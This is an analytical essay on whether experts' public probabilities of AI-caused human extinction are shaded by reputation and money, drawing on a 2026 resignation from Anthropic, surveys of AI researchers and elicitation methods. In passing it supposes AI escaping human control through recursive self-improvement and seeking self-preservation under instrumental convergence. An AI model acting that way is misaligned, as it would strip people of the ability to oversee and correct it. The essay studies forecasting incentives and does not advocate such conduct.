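
In the models, a forecaster who is unsure of her own ability shifts her forecast toward what her audience already believes. An economist's clients roughly agree about next year's growth, but an AI expert's audiences share no such prior about extinction. A legislator who has never thought about extinction may expect a number close to zero, while a foundation that funds research on AI catastrophes has presumably decided that the risk is substantial. An expert who gives the number one of them expects will stand out to the other.

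According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, people inside AI labs can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. To outsiders, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing, just before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe.

Suppose an expert believes the probability of extinction from AI is 10%. She dislikes stating a number that differs from her belief as much as she dislikes stating one that differs from what her audience expects, and in both cases her discomfort grows with the square of the difference. The audience expectations in the table are made up.

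| Whose opinion she cares about | What they expect | What she says |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | – | 10% |
| Legislators | 2% | 6% |
| Safety researchers | 30% | 20% |
| Both groups equally | 2% and 30% | 13% |

If the expert can talk to each group privately, she will tell one 6% and the other 20%. In public she has to give both the same number, and her answer of 13% is fairly close to what she believes only because the pressures from the two groups nearly cancel.

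These are inferences from models of economists and other advisers, not measurements of AI experts. The models also allow the opposite, since an expert who is confident of her ability may want to show it by naming a number far from what her audience expects.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

In September 2026, all these audiences heard the same statements at once. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes his thread on X, in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...".

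Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), backed him within minutes. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that present models pose little risk. He was worried about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning such a system.

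Hubinger's "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 60%. It resembles the vague messages that forecasters send in the reputational models, though Hubinger may have had no exact number in mind.

Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views within days. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The Pentagon rejected the warning, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

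Other reactions appear in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a profile of Coxon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips for training AI, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Within days, the heads of rival laboratories agreed it was time to slow down. President Trump said the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president. China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering".

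Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon but found his account of the two companies disconcerting and plausible. Talking Points Memo, a political news site, described left-leaning critics who assumed the industry was just trying to scare people. AI's boosters suspected a coordinated plot to bring in global regulation that would suit the biggest companies. Coxon said he decided on his own to leave, then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. However, researchers at nonprofits concerned with catastrophic risk quickly amplified what he wrote.

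Hubinger's post also came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Axios reported that many people saw the post as either a communications disaster or "a calculated dose of fear marketing".

### Do the warnings advertise the product?

One charge is that warnings of extinction serve as marketing, since an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of routine office work. Anthropic's pitch to investors makes this charge more plausible. In a video for the share sale, described in Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026), the co-founder Tom Brown explained how the company trains the same model with ever less computing power. He said this could speed up further as Anthropic approaches recursive self-improvement, with Claude finding the savings itself. Brown was promoting to investors the same process that Hubinger feared,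 because a more capable system is both worth more and harder to control.

Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, replied that if the warnings were marketing, they were "a massive failure", because good marketing doesn't invite the government to stop the product. Politicians were using the warnings to call for hearings and pauses just when Anthropic and OpenAI both had to grow quickly to justify their valuations.

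Anthropic's share prospectus, published on 26 October, partly supports him. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company listed public backlash and stricter regulation after a safety incident among the things that could hurt its business. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* reports that Anthropic also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that some people "within our organization" hold this concern.

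A prospectus is weak evidence of how seriously a company takes a risk, however. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves out a serious risk, whereas adding one more to the list has little downside. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, told CBS News that long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic's list took up 93 of 335 pages. SpaceX, which isn't accused of using extinction warnings as advertising, listed its risks over 38 of about 250 pages.

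Anthropic's share sale doesn't show whether the warnings lowered the price, raised it or made no difference, because nobody can observe what investors would have paid without them. The company raised $81 billion in the largest offering ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) put its value at $1.3 trillion after the first day's trading. In September Axios had mentioned a possible $2 trillion.

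In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls all such charges "clearly false". His most direct evidence concerns people with no AI company to promote. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 10% or more. He also points to when company leaders began to worry. Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he had no job in the technology industry. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped rival organisations could be made to cooperate on safety.

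This is strong evidence that Amodei didn't invent the danger to sell shares. It is weaker evidence about how his company talks about the danger now, since a firm can sincerely believe in a risk and still choose when and how forcefully to mention it. Alexander also claims that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people outside them, but he offers no comparable survey of company staff to support this. Christiano, one of the people he cites for having left the industry, had joined OpenAI's board five weeks before the post appeared.

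A related charge is that talk of extinction distracts from nearer harms. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* mentions critics who think companies want to keep regulators away from other issues, such as the building of data centres. Kantrowitz expects the opposite effect, because AI was already unpopular and the warnings may well lead to pauses in data centre construction.

### Do they invite rules that favour large firms?

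David Sacks, an AI investor and informal adviser to Trump, accuses Anthropic of pursuing a "regulatory capture agenda". If AI is dangerous enough, governments may trust only a few large companies to build it, and a company with thousands of staff can afford compliance costs that would bankrupt a start-up.

Anthropic has tried to write some of the rules. It shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. According to the blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the bill would also have made it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a company's system. Nathan Calvin, a critic, included the bill in a list of reasons to doubt the company. Amodei replied publicly at length, listing steps that had lost Anthropic money or goodwill, including supporting the California safety law SB 53, delaying the release of its Mythos model and refusing to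 sell to Chinese companies.

SB 53 fits the capture theory badly, because its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The draft bill fits it better. But even a company that wanted every advantage from regulation could believe AI is dangerous, so its lobbying is weak evidence of whether Hubinger's 10% is his real estimate. Sacks also has a financial interest, because regulation could reduce the value of his investments.

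### Who profits from a high number, and who from a low one?

If everyone agreed that AI posed no serious danger, alignment researchers would have trouble finding work, and the organisations that employ them and the foundations that exist to fund them would struggle too. People whose salaries depend on a problem have an incentive to see it as large, and they may not notice that incentive.

The usual reply is that such people chose the work because they were already worried. Amodei's own history fits this, and a researcher who wanted only money would do better to build the models. But self-selection can bias survey results even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose one AI researcher in ten believes the probability is 40%, the rest believe it is 2%, and only the worried tenth go into safety research. A survey of safety researchers will then find an average of 40%, although the average among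 all AI researchers is 5.8%.

The same reasoning applies to people with a stake in low estimates. Three researchers shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, and the one who says he isn't worried, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), answer critics who say the company's work will destroy the world. They complain that these critics have no standard argument to respond to. The founders have a financial motive to dismiss these critics, but they may also have started the company because they thought the risk was small. A financial motive doesn't show that LeCun's argument or theirs is wrong.

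Developers' interests are more mixed than this suggests, because they also speak to their own staff. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that Coxon, speaking at Stanford in November, said the laboratories want to go as fast as possible and "only give lip service to slowing down" so that worried employees don't leave. He was giving his reading of the companies' finances, not reporting something an executive had admitted to him. If he is right, an executive has a reason to sound worried to employees and calm to customers.

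### Fame and ridicule

Kantrowitz thinks the warnings hurt AI companies but can make a career for a whistleblower, who can expect podcast appearances, book deals and job offers from anti-AI lobby groups. He adds that this doesn't invalidate what whistleblowers say.

Self-employed economists made the forecasts furthest from the consensus, and a former AI company employee known for a warning is in a somewhat similar position. The Rolodex hypothesis suggests that journalists writing about recessions call the economist known for the gloomiest forecast. Journalists writing about AI may likewise call the expert known for the highest p(doom).

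Fame would be a bad reason to resign, though, because resigning was very unlikely to bring it. AI researchers had published dire warnings for years without anything like this response, and Coxon, who had barely any online footprint, says it surprised him. He also had no reputation as a campaigner. A friend had once tried to persuade him to give up pretraining because it might be dangerous for the world, and he had carried on with it.

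Naming a probability brings ridicule more predictably than it brings rewards. Talking Points Memo compared p(doom) to late-night talk in a student dormitory and imagined employees introducing themselves as an "under 10% guy" or a "50+ guy". It supposed that some would choose 27% to be cheeky or to stand out. The joke resembles the contest theory, but the writer was guessing at people's reasons. Kantrowitz makes the more serious criticism that the risk cannot be quantified at all, and he thinks adding a percentage makes guesswork look like mathematics.

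People outside AI may mock an expert who gives a high probability of extinction, and colleagues who are more worried may find a low one naive. An expert can avoid both reactions by refusing to give a number, so lists of published estimates do not include experts who refuse.

### Do worried experts understate their fears?

Coxon rejected the marketing charge in his first thread and made the opposite one, that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. He named nobody, so outsiders can't compare their public and private statements.

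In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour had made the harsher accusation that people in AI safety who privately thought AI development should stop were publicly supporting milder policies to seem reasonable and keep their influence. They were mainly criticizing policy recommendations, but the same motive would also affect the probabilities people give. If everyone who is alarmed speaks moderately, legislators will conclude that few people are alarmed, and the next person who speaks plainly will sound more extreme than she is.

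*What just happened?* makes the related complaint that the same community was, until recently, unwilling to criticise the companies building the most advanced AI. The essay blames a strategic and emotional commitment to almost never calling out people who misused the community's arguments. Advocates who want access to a company or a minister have good reason to avoid such criticism. They also have the reason that Morris's adviser had for keeping quiet about a good share, because a fanatic would give the same warning and they could be mistaken for one even if theirs were true.

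Climate science offers a precedent in which researchers could check forecasts against events. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, reviewed studies that compared climate projections with later observations. They found that scientists had underpredicted at least some important features of global warming, especially in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and had overpredicted less often, although critics had frequently accused them of alarmism. The review attributed the underprediction to scientific norms of restraint, scepticism and moderation, which make dramatic results seem less professional.

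The comparison needs some care because anyone who picks out the quantities that changed most will find that even honest forecasters were too cautious about them, as with growth forecasts in boom years. The rarity of errors in the other direction is better evidence, although errors that share a cause don't count as separate confirmations.

Climate scientists also worked under different norms. They wrote long reports by consensus, and governments had to approve each report's summary for policymakers line by line. AI researchers post their own probabilities on social media, apparently without much embarrassment. The climate precedent is probably more relevant to an academic who fears sounding unscientific than to an employee of Anthropic, where a high number is not unusual.

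### What does a resignation prove?

Anyone can state a probability without giving anything up, so listeners look for signs of sacrifice. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested (become his to keep). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Mills contrasts him with researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. Coxon probably gave up a lot, since most of his former colleagues had become multimillionaires by the day of the share sale, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). Alexander also cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, at a possible cost of $2 million in equity.

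Such acts are evidence of sincerity because an insincere person would usually find them too expensive. Suppose resigning costs a researcher $2 million in shares, and she expects to earn $500,000 from speaking and writing about it. She will resign only if doing so is worth more than $1.5 million to her for other reasons, such as her conscience. If she expected to earn $3 million, an opportunist in her position would resign too. A costly act is therefore evidence of sincerity only to the extent that it costs more than the person could expect to gain.

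Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, which complicates his case. At Stanford on 9 November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked whether keeping them undermined his credibility. Coxon called the shares "blood money" and conceded that giving them up would let him take the moral high ground, but said he liked money. After several days of mockery, he promised to donate their entire value to unnamed AI safety organisations.

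This embarrassed him more than it weakened the evidence. If warnings hurt AI companies, as Kantrowitz argues, Coxon was speaking against his own financial interest. His shares count against his sincerity only if the marketing theory is true and alarm raises their value. They do make it easier for him to afford what he gave up at Anthropic. His pledge removes much of the financial interest, though it will cost him nothing until he carries it out, and he plans to work for a nonprofit, perhaps in AI safety.

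Staying in the job doesn't prove insincerity either. By Coxon's account, many people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe they must get there first because nobody else will act responsibly. Someone with that belief could honestly give a 10% probability of extinction and keep working there. Coxon told the Stanford audience that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more effect by staying and doing safety research. He didn't rule out going back.

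A company's sacrifices are harder to interpret than a person's. Amodei conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for every item on his list. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* accepts that the steps were costly but argues that other legitimate considerations had compelled the company to take several of them. A refusal to sell to Chinese firms, for instance, could reflect fear of catastrophe, patriotism or a wish to please Washington.

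We can't infer a probability from any of these acts. A researcher who would give up $2 million to avoid a 3% risk of killing everyone would also give it up to avoid a 60% risk. People can also make sacrifices for false beliefs. Marcus thought Coxon's claims about the near future were sincere but exaggerated. He also argued that most of the worried insiders know very little about the fields involved in the extinction scenarios they imagine. Coxon trained language models, so he saw up close how fast they were improving, but that work gave him no special knowledge of, say, epidemics.

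On 13 November, Coxon wrote that a chart from Anthropic's presentation to investors had been an important factor in his decision. Since the chart runs to October 2026, a month after he left, he must have meant the trend or an earlier version of the chart. It shows improvements in pretraining efficiency on a vertical axis with no figures, and according to a footnote, the placement of its points is purely illustrative. The slide's origin is unconfirmed. Omar Khattab of MIT thought the footnote meant the chart had no content, while a former Anthropic engineer called the wording standard legal language and took the chart seriously. Coxon said he wished he could discuss the absolute numbers but would keep to the confidentiality agreement he had signed.

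## Do stated probabilities of AI extinction show signs of shading?

AI experts have reasons to shade their probabilities of extinction either upward or downward, but those incentives don't show what anyone did. By comparing forecasts with outcomes, researchers found that economists and analysts exaggerated. Without an outcome, no one can calculate the errors that the orthogonality test correlates or count how often forecasts overshoot, as Bernhardt and colleagues' test requires.

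Waiting for a forecast's date to pass wouldn't help much. Suppose 1,000 experts each state a probability that AI will kill everyone by 2036. If someone is alive to check in 2037, the outcome is 0, so each expert's error equals her forecast. Forecasts and errors then correlate perfectly, and the orthogonality test would indicate exaggeration even if all 1,000 experts were honest. The test made sense for *Business Week*'s economists because they forecast growth in 33 different years, some better than expected and some worse, whereas the 1,000 extinction forecasts all share one outcome.

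### Tests that need no outcome

Revisions to an honest forecast should be unpredictable, and researchers can check this before the outcome is known. If an expert thinks an event is 10% likely today but knows she will think it 20% likely next year, she already has reason to say 20%. An expert who raises her estimate a little every year is probably holding something back or learning too slowly. This check requires a series of dated estimates of the same event from the same person.

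Shading could also show up when an expert's circumstances change but her information doesn't.

| Comparison for the same person | Sign of shading | Other explanation | Has anyone done it for AI extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named and anonymous | The number changes | Less care over anonymous answers | Apparently not |
| Before and after changing employer | The number jumps | A change of mind that prompted the move | Only anecdotes |
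| Before and after seeing others' numbers | The public number moves but a confidential one doesn't | Learning, if both move | In part, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where forecasters saw one another's estimates |

Alexander's observation that current staff, former staff and outsiders all raise the alarm helps little with the employer test. It compares different people, so it can't show whether anyone's stated probability changed when they joined or left.

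Paul Christiano's case shows how hard it is to tell from a single example whether someone is shading a forecast. He left OpenAI in 2021 and later, by Alexander's account, gave a 50/50 chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of losing control in the very near term. The second statement concerned a different event and a nearer period, so the change from a number to a phrase doesn't necessarily reflect tact toward a new employer. *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, by Ghaffary, reports that he also said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable, which he would be unlikely to say if he were trying to please the company.

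### Geoffrey Hinton's two numbers

Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award and Nobel Prize winner who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, gave two probabilities for the existential threat in a 2024 video. He said he actually thought the risk was above 50%, but added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". Taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he put the plausible figure at 10 to 20%.

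This could be rational deference. Other informed people's opinions are evidence, and someone whose estimate is far above theirs should suspect that he has missed something. If so, 50% corresponds to the raw signal in the growth example, and 10 to 20% is his honest forecast.

It could also be conformity. He said he "actually" thought the risk was higher, and he gave other people's disagreement as his reason for not saying so. If he believes 50% after taking other people's views into account, then stating 10 to 20% is herding.

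His remark about everybody's opinions suggests deference. He also disclosed the higher number on camera, which someone anxious to seem moderate would be unlikely to do. How far he should defer depends on where the other opinions come from. If his acquaintances all rely on the same few arguments, their opinions should count for less than the same number of independent ones. If they have softened their own figures to fit in, he is deferring to figures that are already shaded.

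An experiment could separate deference from conformity. Researchers would tell experts what their colleagues think, then ask a random half for an estimate to publish and the other half for a confidential one. Deference would move both groups' estimates toward the colleagues' view, while conformity would mainly move the published ones.

Either way, publishing only the adjusted figure misleads anyone who combines it with other people's figures. Suppose one expert privately puts the probability at 55%, each of four others puts it at 5%, and all five are equally well informed. The average is 15%, the middle of Hinton's range. The table shows the average a reader gets from the published numbers.

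| What they publish | The worried expert | Each of the other four | Reader's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's own view | 55% | 5% | 15% |
| Only the worried expert adjusts | 15% | 5% | 7% |
| Everyone adjusts | 15% | 15% | 15% |

In the middle row, the reader counts the consensus twice. The worried expert has already given his own view only a fifth of the weight, and the reader then gives the stated probability a fifth of the weight, so the original 55% counts for one twenty-fifth. If everyone adjusts, the average is correct, but five people appear to have reached 15% independently when none of them did.

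A reader who saw both of Hinton's numbers could avoid this, but lists tend to print only one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for instance, gives his estimate as 10 to 20%. Other sources give different figures. Alexander cites "between 10% and 50%" from 2023. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", and added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

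That last answer is compatible with believing that the overall probability is above 50%, since most of the risk could come after the decade. It also matches the figure and period that Evan Hubinger had just made famous. Calling someone else's estimate reasonable is a weaker claim than giving it as one's own, but people who compile lists of p(doom)s may not record the difference.

### What AI researchers answer in surveys

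Most AI researchers have never announced a p(doom), so surveys are the only way to learn what they would say. Katja Grace has led four large ones for the research group AI Impacts, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The last two went to researchers who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals. Her team ran the latest in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026.

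Respondents who got the general question estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Other respondents got one of two variants at random, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. One added "within the next 100 years", and the other was about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI.

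The 2024 figures below come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The 2023 mean comes from Kestin and Soares's *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and the shares of respondents giving at least 10% that year come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

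| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | about 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Respondents analysed | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median, general question | 5% | 10% |
| Mean, general question | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Gave at least 10% | 38 to 51%, depending on the question | 51%, all three versions combined |

The median doubled in a year, but opinion moved much less than that suggests. The mean rose by only about an eighth. Because people answer in round numbers, a median of 5% can jump to 10% as soon as slightly more than half of respondents say 10% or more.

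The wording of the question affects the answers at least as much as the year of the survey. In 2023 the median was 10% for the question about losing control and 5% for the general question. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Different people answered each version, so the contradiction is in the group's answers rather than any one person's. Naming a mechanism apparently makes the outcome easier to imagine.

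Karger and colleagues, who ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, found a far larger effect. When they gave people examples of rare events and asked for odds in the form "1 in X", the answers were nearly a million times lower than when they asked for percentages. AI Impacts replies that someone who believed the risk was one in a million would round to 0 or 1%, not 5%, and that nobody seems to have repeated the result. But if wording can move answers that far even occasionally, comparing differently worded surveys can't reveal a few percentage points of shading.

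Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* thought the 2023 questions encouraged alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, objected that some questions told respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part, complained that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The control question suggests that specifying this might raise the probabilities respondents give.

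Portfolio cites another survey, in which more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about a nearer problem. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83% thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

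### Who answers, and who doesn't

Nine in ten of the researchers invited in 2024 did not reply. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the results would overstate how worried the field is. Christiano considered the possible size of this bias in a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, the 40% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance in 2023 would correspond to about 20% of the whole field. Under the same assumption, the 51% in 2024 would correspond to 26%.

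AI Impacts has several reasons to think the bias in 2023 was smaller than that. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of people who answered any question finished the survey, so few quit when they reached the extinction questions. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% as everyone else, so campaigners can't have produced that figure.

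These checks are weaker evidence about researchers who stay away because they find the subject silly. Dietterich read the questions and declined to take part. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people with less email, and objected that it left out AI ethics conferences. The response rate has fallen by a third since AI Impacts made its checks.

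The survey probably also under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because AI Impacts draws its invitees from conferences where those companies publish less and less. These researchers have the most to gain or lose from stating a probability publicly, so the survey has the least data on the people for whom evidence of shading would be most useful.

There is little reason to suspect that reputation distorts everyone else's answers. AI Impacts doesn't publish respondents' names with their answers. Economists can answer an anonymous survey with a forecast they have already given to clients, but most AI researchers have no such forecast to reuse.

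However, the matching medians may also mean that 5% is just the number that circulates among AI researchers, since people who have barely considered the question give the same median as the whole group. In the models, a forecaster without a private signal can only repeat the prior. Repeating 5% would therefore be honest for researchers with nothing to add, but those who know more could be either honest or herding. AI Impacts notes that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar and somewhat higher numbers, which suggests that their thinking had at least some effect.

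One series from these surveys can be put through the revision check, though it is about AI capabilities rather than extinction. Respondents estimated when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, then 2059, 2047 and 2042. It moved closer every time, as it would if researchers were slow to admit how fast AI was advancing. But three moves in the same direction happen by chance one time in four, and the respondents weren't the same people each time.

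### Why famous people's numbers are higher

*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from eleven well-known people, ranging from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. With each range counted as its midpoint, the median is 20%, twice the median in the 2024 survey. Five of the eleven gave more than 25%, while 26% of survey respondents gave 25% or more.

The list would look much the same if everyone on it were sincere, so it is weak evidence that people exaggerate in public. Many of those on it became known for their views on this question. A researcher with an unremarkable 5% has little reason to announce it, and journalists have little reason to ask.

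The numbers also describe different events.

| Person | Figure | Event | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | Human extinction | None given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70%, reportedly | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | about 80% | AI kills everyone | None given |
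| Paul Christiano | 50% | "Doom" | Shortly after human-level AI |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |

The first two rows come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the next two from Alexander and the last from Ghaffary. Williams's figure is conditional, and his overall probability could be much lower. If he gave regulation or a slowdown an even chance and thought it would cut the risk to 10%, his overall probability would be 40%. Amodei's 25% could include disasters that most people survive. The survey question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and Grace acknowledges that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the answers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* nevertheless presents a mean of 14.4% from the 2023 survey as "extinction risk".

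Irving's estimate also appears in a series of on-the-record interviews that Palisade Research, a nonprofit, held with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. His colleague Mary Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and admits that people from safety teams are over-represented and that those who agreed to be interviewed mostly had something to say.

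### Do people who know the arguments worry more?

If estimates varied with what experts know, some of the disagreement would reflect private information rather than shading. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with experience in AI how well they knew various ideas from AI safety research and how far they agreed with nine statements. Field didn't ask them for probabilities.

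The people who knew the safety literature least were the least concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Safety researchers' average agreement that catastrophic risks are generally overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

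The evidence is weaker than it appears. The safety researchers' nine averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven researchers answered. Most came from a fellowship in which Field was also taking part. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, had a correlation of only −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. According to Field's summary, only 21% had heard of the idea, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or better.

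Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from rejecting them. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and people who find the idea far-fetched stop reading early. To test whether reading changes minds, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts. Three warned about technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not discuss extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance.

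A longer event had a clearer effect. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard. Greg Kestin, a physics teacher there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, which lasted about an hour, audience members anonymously answered the AI Impacts question, choosing from seven ranges and assuming that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

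Kestin and Soares matched 89 people's earlier and later answers. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. The 15 who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine raising their estimate and none lowering it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

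A test for conformity needs this before-and-after design, but the audience heard an argument, not one another's numbers. Newcomers had the most to learn, so learning from the argument alone would produce this pattern. They may also have been the most willing to agree with a confident speaker, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people might have felt social pressure to report a higher risk. Anonymity protects people's reputations but doesn't remove a wish to be agreeable. Asking the same people again a month later would show how much of the change lasted.

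The speaker was one of the two people who ran the study, which is another reason for caution. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left unconvinced, the matched answers overstate the shift. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are unusual too, as their starting median shows. Those who knew more about the subject were not more concerned beforehand, unlike the more knowledgeable of Field's experts.

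### What laboratory staff say to each other

*Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, The Straits Times' version of a *New York Times* report, gives some support to Jacob Coxon's claim that senior people sound calmer in the press than in private. After Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in a company chat that it was "what we've all been saying" and was now "just public-facing". A dozen employees of several AI companies described similar conversations in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners.

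People speaking in an office chat have an audience too. In the days after a colleague's resignation made headlines around the world, an employee who thought the colleague was exaggerating might well have kept quiet. The people described by the reporters' sources were organising to raise awareness of the risks, so they are unlikely to be typical of staff.

Some of the concern was always public. Ghaffary reports that more than 1,000 staff across the major companies had signed a petition in July for a way to slow AI development. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* quotes Samuel Marks, who leads work on scalable oversight at Anthropic, as writing that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. He specified that he was speaking for himself, not the company.

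The chat messages are weak evidence that some employees were more worried than they admitted in public. Neither message included a probability, so they can't show how far anyone's public number was from a private one.

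## Can an unscored probability be elicited so that reputation distorts it less?

Researchers can pay an expert for something they can check, such as predicting what other people will say, even though nobody can pay her for being right about extinction. This helps only if the payment doesn't replace her concern for her reputation with another reason to misreport.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

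In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing capable forecasters into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer she comes to the other group's median forecast. She expects the others to be competent and to try hard, so her best guess at their answer should also be her best guess at the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, meaning an answer that people who can't communicate choose because each expects the others to choose it.

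Forecasters rewarded for agreeing with one another could do equally well with less accurate answers. If Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only by giving the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century, they can all win by saying zero and doing no research. Karger and colleagues propose including at least one forecaster who will certainly do the research. If the others know this, they can win only by doing it too.

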